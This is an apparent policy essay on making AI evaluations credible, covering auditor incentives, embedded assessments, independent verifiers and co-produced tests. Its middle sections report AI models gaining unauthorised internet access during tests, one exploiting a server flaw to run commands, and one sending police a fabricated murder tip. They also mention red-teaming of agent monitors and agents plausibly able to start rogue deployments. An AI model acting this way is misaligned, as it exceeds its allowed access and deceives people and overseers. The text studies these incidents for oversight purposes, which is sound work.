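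The plants still chose and paid their auditors. Control plants that reported a payment gave an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, which they selected at random. The other plants kept the old system. The new one had four parts:

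- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched those repeat measurements, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

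Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would look plausible and attract little attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report false compliance. The plants they audited then cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants improved most. Those plants risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for plants far over the limit.

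Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more truthfully about plants that could not choose or pay them than about plants that could. The improvement therefore did not come simply from the reform attracting more honest auditors.

Because the changes were made together, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from central payment alone. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor on a fixed fee could take a bribe, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. They also caution that the result may not apply to other industries or countries.

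The reform would be harder to copy in AI for two reasons. Two laboratories that measure the same chimney can expect similar readings, but organisations that run the same AI benchmark on the same model often report different scores, so it is less clear how to tie an evaluator's pay to accuracy. The Gujarat regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, which gave plants a reason to respond to accurate reports. The experiment is most relevant to second-party evaluation, where it is a strong warning that certification, rotation and the threat of disqualification may not be enough while the client chooses and pays the evaluator. Most evaluations in system cards don't involve an outside evaluator, even one hired by the developer.

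### What developers can do better than outsiders

Outsiders could not simply take over all the testing. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper from Oxford's Martin School, weighs companies' conflicts of interest against the information and skill that evaluation requires. It proposes nine criteria for choosing who should develop a test, and it includes AI companies among the possible developers, along with governments, government contractors and grant-funded third parties.

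In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, describes outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement, because internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and how they built them. It says outsiders can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, test the same safety claim with their own methods, or supply expertise and extra staff.

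Only the first two do much about self-interest. A virologist who helps a company write better questions may improve the test without reducing the company's control over it. The forum, an association of developers, also lets developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. Its point about knowledge is still a good one, since a company can test a model repeatedly during training, while most outside evaluators see only a nearly finished version through an external interface.

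Access also lets a company search its own records on a scale outsiders could not match. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests before release. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. In a later search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic identified four models that had reached the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that all four cases happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Outside testers can apparently cause problems as well as find them, but the public has only Anthropic's account of the misunderstanding.

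On 9 October Anthropic admitted to further incidents, discovered in late September, in which Claude models had exploited basic flaws in outside organisations' software, submitted real forms, and got round restrictions on public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's code, and used it to run commands and finish its calculations.

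On 18 July, while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. It claimed to recall someone near the scene who matched a description, although the page had described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police in the week of its public report, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

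People tend to believe a company that reports something to its own disadvantage, but the Dutch psychiatrists seem to have distrusted good news in general, without giving companies extra credit for candour. They rated the trial at 5.10 for credibility when it showed the new drug to be no better than an existing one and to have important side effects, and at 4.29 when it showed a clear benefit. The difference was as large when the summary disclosed no company funding.

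Some parts of a genuine admission are more credible than others. Anthropic had nothing to gain by inventing the incidents, so readers have good reason to believe that they happened. Its judgement that they had "minimal real-world impact" and were less severe than some earlier ones is in its own favour, so it deserves the same caution as any other claim of safety. The police disagreed at least about the delay, calling it "unacceptable". The company's motives are also less clear than they first appear, because it had to tell the affected agencies and could not count on all of them to stay quiet. The Philadelphia department issued its own press release on the same day.

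Voluntary admissions may become rarer as duties to disclose grow. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that on the day of the October disclosure, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with such incidents. Readers can infer less about a company's honesty from a disclosure it was required to make, but required disclosures don't depend on that honesty.

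### Remedies and what each one fixes

A company can make its own assessment more credible by publishing someone else's criticism beside it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR. Readers could compare the three, although Anthropic had chosen the question and written the main document.

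More ambitious proposals would take some of the decisions away from the developer.

| Remedy | Where it limits self-interest | What it can leave to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors who work inside the company | Effort and reporting, because they can see what the staff tried and found | Who comes, for how long and what they may examine |
| Audits graded by depth | Wording, because the grade shows how much depends on the company's word | The choice of auditor and the payment |
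| Licensed verifiers | The choice of tests, if a public body sets the criteria | The choice among licensed organisations |
| A shared fund that assigns and pays evaluators | The choice and payment of the evaluator | Access to the model and to internal records |

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's, usually by working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating its models' break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The assessors could not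 question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

METR also completed a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies let it test their most capable internal models and see some private information about how they used them. The main conclusion, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people's knowledge. METR calls its own *Frontier Risk Report* the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind so far.

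The companies allowed METR to publish an unwelcome conclusion, but they kept a say over the evidence. According to a METR thread reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the non-public evidence that METR wanted to use. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything else important to its conclusions. That statement is useful to readers who can't see the secret material, but only if the evaluator would be willing to say so when a company had removed something important.

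In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, committed their companies to hosting embedded assessors. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The evaluator would keep editorial control, and the developer could redact only sensitive information. Unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and the company would publish a plan for responding to recommendations. Outsiders could then see which recommendations the company had accepted, so the plan addresses whether companies act on assessments as well as whether the reporting is honest.

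Kalkar and colleagues are more sceptical. They worry that embedding makes evaluation on the companies' terms seem normal, and they see early tensions over publishing findings as a threat to evaluators' independence. They consider Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" vague. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share its outlook. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are mildly encouraging, because auditors who knew the industry well became much more truthful when their incentives changed.

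*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outside auditors verify a company's safety claims and examine its practices as a whole, including how it uses models internally and how it makes decisions. Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 requires access to more private information and a wider view of the company, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Level 4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

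The grade would help a hospital or a minister who can't assess the methods. A good result from a level 1 audit would mean that the auditor found no problems in what it saw, but without the grade, readers might think it meant there were no problems at all. The grade wouldn't stop a company from hiring a lenient auditor, so the paper also recommends standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between companies and auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Several contributors work for organisations that assess frontier models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the work but would also gain from a larger market for it.

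An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a licensed body of experts that judges whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to study particular uses of a model as well as the model itself. The same model might then need verification when an employer uses it to screen job applicants but not when staff use it to draft emails. They would also let a verifier report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could no longer pass by withholding records.

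California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets bodies earn official recognition as independent verification organisations (IVOs) but does not require developers to use one. Connecticut has created a pilot programme for up to five IVOs.

A licence shows that a verifier is competent, but it does not remove the incentive to please a paying client. Gujarat's auditors were certified, and the American government had recognised the credit rating agencies that banks paid before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and those securities collapsed with the housing market.

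*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, which cover access to models, pay that depends on the result, and recusal for conflicts of interest. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* goes further and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. It argues that philanthropy has filled the funding gap so far but is too unpredictable and too small to support the field.

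Kalkar and colleagues think the payments must be compulsory. In their design, one body decides which verifiers qualify, and a separately governed administrator collects the money, assigns the verifiers and pays them. Companies could not choose their verifier, but they could object to one because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement with the fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the US drug regulator's reviews.

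They also describe how voluntary funding can leave an oversight body dependent on the company it oversees. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. The trust is legally separate from Meta, but the board relies on further payments from the company to keep operating.

The fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would not pay verifiers more for finding more failures, since that could encourage exaggeration. In Gujarat, auditors instead earned more when their results agreed with an independent measurement, whether that measurement was high or low. Part of the proposed fund would be reserved for repeating evaluations, which could eventually support a similar bonus if evaluators learned to reproduce one another's scores.

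Few evaluators exist, and a fund cannot create more. If the same organisations appear in every developer's system cards, random assignment will often choose one that already has ties to the company. Evaluators would also need a legal guarantee of access, because developers may cooperate less with evaluators they didn't choose.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. Each developer must hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment.

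## Producing assessments together with the people they affect

Independent payment can make auditors more honest, but they may still answer a question that no hospital is asking or ignore the people the system affects. Co-production addresses both problems by making the assessment jointly with the people who will use it or be affected by it, starting with the choice of questions. Its advocates expect the resulting assessments to be more useful for readers' decisions and to meet less resistance.

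### From consultation to control

Suppose evaluators want to test an AI system that summarises patients' records. They could consult nurses and patients about a draft plan and then make every decision themselves. They could share the decisions, so that the test goes ahead only once nurses and patients have agreed to the questions and the standard for a good summary. Or a patients' organisation could control the test by setting the questions and hiring the evaluators. Consultation alone is not co-production, because the evaluators can ignore what they hear.

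Researchers often use the word "coproduction" more loosely. Oliver, Kothari and Mays (2019), in *The dark side of coproduction*, found that it was used for everything from consultation on topics to placing researchers inside government agencies. Williams, Sarre and colleagues (2020), in *Lost in the shadows*, reply that the term should apply only when researchers give up some control to patients or other citizens, including over the research questions.

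*Embedding health literacy research and best practice* describes a health service in Western Sydney whose early partnerships often consisted of hospital staff asking for advice on research that was already complete. Later, staff, patients and researchers began developing projects together from the start.

Partners can also share some stages of the work and leave others to specialists. *Co-production of a systematic review on decision coaching* cites an analysis of 32 studies of systematic reviews, which gather and combine the existing research on a question. People who would use the reviews usually helped frame the question and interpret the findings, but less often helped search for studies or analyse data. AI evaluations could sensibly follow the same pattern. Nurses, for example, know which mistakes in a model's summary would endanger a patient, but they don't need to calculate how often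 the model makes them.

### People who use a report and people the system affects

Users of an evaluation report, such as a manager choosing a hospital's software, can base a decision on it. Affected people, such as the hospital's patients, live with the consequences of that decision. Some people are both, such as a doctor who can decline to use a tool but has to work in a hospital that relies on it.

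Health researchers often group decision-makers with the people their decisions affect. *Engaging policy-makers, heath system managers, and policy analysts* defines "knowledge users" as people likely to use research to make decisions, and includes both patients and health ministers. A patient may use research to choose a treatment, but has little say over which AI system the hospital buys. Under this definition, an evaluator who invites only managers or only patients can claim to have involved knowledge users.

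Users mainly add salience. The hospital manager knows when the contract expires, which other products are available and what result would rule a product out. *Can Systems Thinking Become "The Way We Do Things?"* discusses interviews with policy-makers who worked with a research centre on preventive health. Those who were not direct partners on its projects found its work less useful. They may have been less interested to begin with, but the finding fits the idea that people get more from research they helped to plan.

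Involving affected people mainly makes an assessment more legitimate. They can insist that a test cover a harm that managers would rather ignore, and they are more likely to accept a result if their objections had a chance of changing it. They also have knowledge that evaluators lack. For example, patients know what they leave out when they describe their symptoms, which matters when testing a medical chatbot.

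An assessment can lose credibility if outsiders suspect that either group steered the result. A minister who has championed an AI system may favour easy tests, and a group campaigning to ban it may favour impossible ones. For a frontier model, the user with the most power to act on an assessment is usually the developer. If evaluators choose the questions with the developer alone, their work comes close to a first-party evaluation published under an outsider's name. The developer's knowledge is still valuable, but someone else has to be able to overrule the developer on what to test.

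### Aquifer models and rainfall forecasts

Cash and colleagues compared places that faced similar environmental problems but connected scientists with users in different ways. One comparison concerned the High Plains Aquifer, the underground water that farmers across much of the US Great Plains depend on. The aquifer was showing increasing signs of overuse.

In southwest Nebraska, a local water district and a county agricultural adviser have organised computer modelling of the aquifer since the 1970s. Farmers and state officials say what they want to know, such as how fast the water table would fall if the district capped pumping or if farmers switched from maize to wheat. The US Geological Survey contributes modelling skill and peer review, university researchers add economics and crop science, and the district's technicians measure the wells.

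Several water districts in Texas had no such arrangement. By the late 1990s their managers were ready to restrict pumping, but lacked the information to convince local people that restrictions were worthwhile or to work out which would be effective. They were only beginning to build links with university researchers, the Geological Survey and state officials.

The other comparison concerned forecasts of El Niño. The Pacific ENSO Applications Center, founded in 1994, connects American climate scientists with the people who manage water, farming and emergencies on US-affiliated Pacific islands. The managers tell the scientists which forecasts they need and supply local measurements of rainfall and streams. The resulting forecasts describe places the managers know, in enough detail to show how rainfall will differ between two sides of an island.

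Southern Africa had no equivalent organisation. An institute at Columbia University in New York did some of the same work but struggled as an outsider. Earlier research found that farmers in the region did not get forecasts in time, did not know how to interpret them, and may have lacked the means to act on them.

Cash and colleagues attribute the successes largely to boundary organisations, which work between researchers and decision-makers and answer to both. Their explanation runs roughly as follows:

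1. The intermediary finds out which choices users face and turns them into questions that scientists can answer, which makes the results salient.
2. Users contribute local data, which improves the models and gives users a reason to believe them.
3. Scientists keep control of the analysis and subject it to peer review, so users' interests do not decide the answer.
4. The intermediary explains the results in terms users understand and brings new groups in as concerns change, which helps the process seem fair.

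The boundary between science and politics therefore lets users influence what scientists study, but not what they find. Accountability helps the intermediary maintain this boundary. A locally elected board can fire Nebraska's district manager, who must also comply with state regulations. The Pacific centre depends on US government money, but local managers can stop cooperating if its forecasts are useless.

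These comparisons make the explanation plausible but do not prove it. Farmers, officials and scientists who already trust one another will find it easier both to build a model together and to act on one. Southern African farmers who lacked the means to respond to a drought forecast would have gained little from even a perfectly designed process. The Great Plains comparison covers only whether managers obtained a usable model, so it does not show whether farmers then pumped less water.

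Comparing one place before and after a change avoids some of these problems. After Canada's fisheries department opened its fish stock assessments to more groups, preliminary interviews suggested that people found the assessments more legitimate and credible. However, the cod stocks had collapsed by then, which could also have changed opinions.

### What health research has measured

Health researchers have studied co-production more systematically, but have rarely examined whether it leads people to use the results. *Designing a co‐productive study to overcome known methodological challenges* cites a review of 122 articles and books, only a handful of which examined what co-production had achieved. It also cites a review of 26 trials, which found that involving patients and the public modestly increased enrolment. *Co-Develop-IT!* (2026) reports moderate-quality evidence that programmes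 designed with patients and others have their intended effect on people who already have long-term diseases. Making a programme more effective is a benefit, but officials do not necessarily adopt whatever works best, as the American cities that ran trials of their own letters showed.

The trial most similar to choosing evaluation questions took place in Abitibi-Témiscamingue, a region of Quebec. Its health authority required six local health centres to choose priorities for improving chronic disease care from a list of 37 quality measures. Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues recruited 83 patients and 89 managers, doctors, nurses and other professionals (*Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement*, 2014). Patients at all six centres first voted for the five measures they considered most important.

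The researchers then randomly selected three centres for patient involvement. Professionals there saw the patients' votes and spent two days agreeing on priorities with five or six of the patients. Professionals at the other three centres held a similar two-day meeting among themselves.

| Agreement between patients' and professionals' priorities (0 = none, 1 = perfect) | Before the meetings | After the meetings |
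|---|---|---|
| Three centres with patient involvement | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Three centres with professionals alone | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Professionals who had met patients gave more weight to getting a timely appointment, which patients had ranked second and no professional at the other centres chose. Patients gave less weight to respect and empathy, which few professionals had supported. Part of the agreement therefore came from patients giving up something they had wanted. The figures do not show whether better arguments or the professionals' higher status persuaded them.

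Professionals in both groups rated the measures they had chosen as equally credible, important and feasible, and were equally willing to use them, so involving patients had no visible effect on credibility or the intention to act. Willingness had little room to increase, since it was high in both groups. The health authority was also writing the chosen priorities into the centres' accountability contracts, so professionals would have had to take them seriously anyway. Patient involvement cost an average of $9,427 per centre, which made the process 17% more expensive, and reaching agreement took 10% longer.

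*The impact of patient advisors on healthcare outcomes*, a systematic review, calls this the most rigorous study it found, but notes that the trial could not assess whether local officials would carry out the priorities. Six centres would have been too few to show whether patient involvement affected this. If three centres had carried out their priorities and three had not, the split would have had a 10% chance of matching the experimental groups exactly, even if patient involvement made no difference.

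### Costs, capture and token participation

Oliver and colleagues describe four kinds of argument for co-production. It may improve the research, make people more likely to use it, be the right way to treat people, or win political support for the findings. They think researchers should decide which of these they want and consider whether a less demanding method would achieve it. An evaluator who only needs to know when a regulator makes its decisions, for example, could ask the regulator without setting up a joint project.

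Joint projects need money, meetings and someone who can stop the loudest participants from dominating. In universities, the work often falls to junior staff and may not help their careers. Officials who take part risk having to admit that a policy is failing or that they have no policy.

Capture is a more serious danger for AI evaluation. Oliver and colleagues warn that partners can use research to justify past decisions, press researchers to frame findings in a particular way, or stop them from publishing unwelcome results. Developers can already do some of this because they control access to models and confidential information, and a joint project could make that control look like partnership.

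Token participation includes people without giving them influence. Powerful participants may dominate the discussion, or researchers may select the comments that suit them. People who feel used may refuse to take part again. Even a well-run project can end up with an unrepresentative group. In the Quebec trial, the researchers tried to select a balanced group, but none of the 17 patients who joined the discussions had only a primary school education, compared with 15% of those who voted. Evaluators could make tokenism easier to detect by publishing the questions they had planned to ask alongside the ones they eventually asked.

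Oliver and colleagues also tentatively suggest when to favour co-production with policy-makers and managers. Whether their conditions support it depends on what evaluators are testing.

| Condition that favours co-production | Testing a frontier model before release | Testing how a hospital uses a model |
|---|---|---|
| People are unlikely to contest the findings | Rarely true | Sometimes true |
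| Participants have few conflicts of interest | False if the developer takes part | Partly true, though managers may defend their purchase |
| The main aim is to use the findings in a decision | True | True |
| The question is how to do something, rather than whether to do it | Often false, because the developer is deciding whether to release | Often true |
| The research needs the cooperation of those who run the programme | True, because evaluators need access | True |
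| Participants have enough time and money | Rarely true before a launch | More often true |

Williams and colleagues object to the first condition. They argue that co-production should open assumptions to challenge, even when a programme is widely regarded as good or its purpose seems settled. They accuse Oliver and colleagues of assuming that problems between researchers and professional partners also arise in work with patients. They attribute many of the drawbacks to universities that underfund and undervalue this work. They also argue that the democratic case for co-production does not need evidence of better results.

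Both sides have a point because they are mostly thinking of different partners. The warning about capture applies strongly to a developer that shares control over a test of its own model, but much less to patients, who can seldom suppress a report. If patients have a right to be heard, they would still have it even if a trial showed that involving them did not increase uptake. But anyone who claims that co-production will make officials act still needs evidence.

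### Emergency planners and a simulated stadium

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes in detail how officials at Carnegie Mellon University came to use an AI tool they had helped to design. The tool simulated a crowd, with a language model deciding what each person would do and say. The researchers worked on it with five members of the university's emergency and crisis communication staff from May 2024 to August 2025. The simulation was a planning tool and did not test the language model's safety, but the planners, like readers of a safety evaluation, had to decide whether to act on results they could not fully check.

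The first version simulated 100 students reacting online to a lockdown announcement. The planners cared about misinformation but did not trust the simulation, because much of the conversation in a real emergency happens in private channels they cannot see. The two groups then agreed to simulate an evacuation of the annual graduation ceremony, which they could observe.

Li and colleagues expanded the simulation in stages to 13,000 people, the size of the real event. In April 2025 the planners began using it to work out where volunteers should stand, and they showed recordings in volunteers' training before that year's ceremony. By August it had led to three proposals. The planners adopted two, new guidance for the volunteers who direct crowds and different procedures for different kinds of emergency. The third, an extra exit, went to a formal feasibility review. In the simulation, the exit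 cut the time for 80% of people to leave by 23%.

Li and colleagues identify five mechanisms that made the simulation useful:

- Planners took it seriously only in situations where they could compare it with something they knew, which ruled out the misinformation version.
- Once it had reproduced an ordinary departure from the stadium, which takes about 20 minutes, they were willing to use it to explore storms and bomb threats.
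- Mistakes drew out knowledge that interviews had missed. When every simulated student moved at the same speed, a planner asked about people with disabilities, and another pointed out that the students' families were missing.
- Details of the setting, such as seating, exits and the wording of announcements, mattered as much as the behaviour of the simulated people.
- The planners' requirements and the simulation's abilities developed together, and results were easiest to use when the planners had the authority to act on them.

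The last mechanism seems to have mattered more than the size of the predicted benefit. The planners could change training and procedures themselves, but a new exit needed other people's approval, and the local police take command during a bomb threat.

The second mechanism is less reassuring. A simulation that correctly predicts how a calm crowd leaves a stadium may still be wrong about a frightened one. Li and colleagues never observed a real emergency, so trust can grow faster than the evidence for it. AI evaluators could create the same problem if officials checked a few easy results and then accepted a prediction about a biological attack.

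The five core participants were directors and emergency specialists, so students, relatives and disabled graduates influenced the design mainly through what the planners knew about them. The project was co-production with users. It had no comparison group, and the same researchers built the tool and studied its reception. Nobody has tested whether the new procedures make an evacuation safer.

### Who chooses the questions in AI evaluations

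In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests for AI systems, released a benchmark called DualChem. It was the first product of a research partnership with CAISSI announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government chose chemistry after Scale asked which areas of national security to start with. Experts then assembled 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions concern ordinary chemical work that could also serve a harmful purpose, because earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly malicious requests.

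Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. They did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although the researchers had expected them to.

Because officials chose the subject, the benchmark should be more salient to them. Scale is also keeping the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, which helps credibility. But Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could easily build similar tests in any field officials cared about, so Scale has a commercial interest in officials finding this one useful. FedScoop mentions no role for chemists who use these models at work or for people a chemical attack might harm, and it names no decision that relied on the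 results.

Other proposals would involve a wider range of people. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, plans to have large panels use commercial AI systems remotely for realistic tasks. According to *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026), panellists will describe how they used, adapted or gave up on each system. FRAME will then turn these accounts into regular indicators, such as whether a tool saves staff time or creates extra work, for leaders deciding whether to deploy it.

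An employer would ask these questions, and FRAME's design should make the answers more salient than a benchmark score. Workers and members of the public would supply most of the evidence, but sponsoring organisations would lead the trials. The panellists would therefore have less control than the farmers in Nebraska, who helped to choose the questions. The paper presents a plan and reports no decision that has changed because of it.

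Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, go further on the choice of questions. They criticise benchmarks for involving few of the people with a stake in the results, and propose that evaluators and those people define the problem, the goals and the evidence together. They point to guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, that begins by identifying the groups an AI system is most likely to harm. This is also a proposal, and the two papers are not independent support for the approach because Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters co-wrote both.

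### A trial that would measure uptake

No published study appears to have measured whether decision-makers use co-produced evaluations of frontier models more than ordinary ones. Researchers could test this in a trial with organisations that deploy models, because there are enough of them to compare.

Researchers could recruit several hundred hospitals that expect to decide within a year whether to let staff use the same model. Nine teams of evaluators would test the model with equal budgets, access and deadlines. Three teams would choose their own questions, three would choose them jointly with hospital managers, and three with both managers and patients. The managers and patients would come from hospitals outside the trial. Each hospital in the trial would receive one team's report, selected at random.

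Before deciding, staff would rate the report's salience, credibility and legitimacy. Six months later, researchers who did not know which kind of report a hospital had received would read its meeting minutes and interview the people who decided. They would record whether those people took the report into account, even if they decided to change nothing. An independent laboratory would also repeat a fifth of each team's tests, as the engineering colleges did for Gujarat's pollution auditors. Without this check, a joint process that produced a flattering but inaccurate report could look like a success.

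Managers may use a report because they helped to write it, even if it is no more relevant than any other. Researchers could separate this effect from the effect of a better report by sending the reports to hospitals that had no part in making them. They could measure the effect of taking part by randomly offering places on the joint teams to some of the managers who volunteered.

The trial would have to be large. If 20% of hospitals would use an ordinary report and 40% would use a co-produced one, researchers would need about 80 hospitals for each kind of report to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 30% would use the co-produced report, they would need nearly 300 for each kind. The true numbers would be somewhat higher, because hospitals that read the same team's report would tend to react similarly.

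There are too few frontier developers and technology ministers to run the same trial with them. A body such as AISI could instead list the tests it was willing to run, pick half at random to design jointly with officials and members of the public, and record which findings were later used in a decision. Because one institute completes only a limited number of tests each year, an answer would probably take several years, and the models and officials would change in the meantime.
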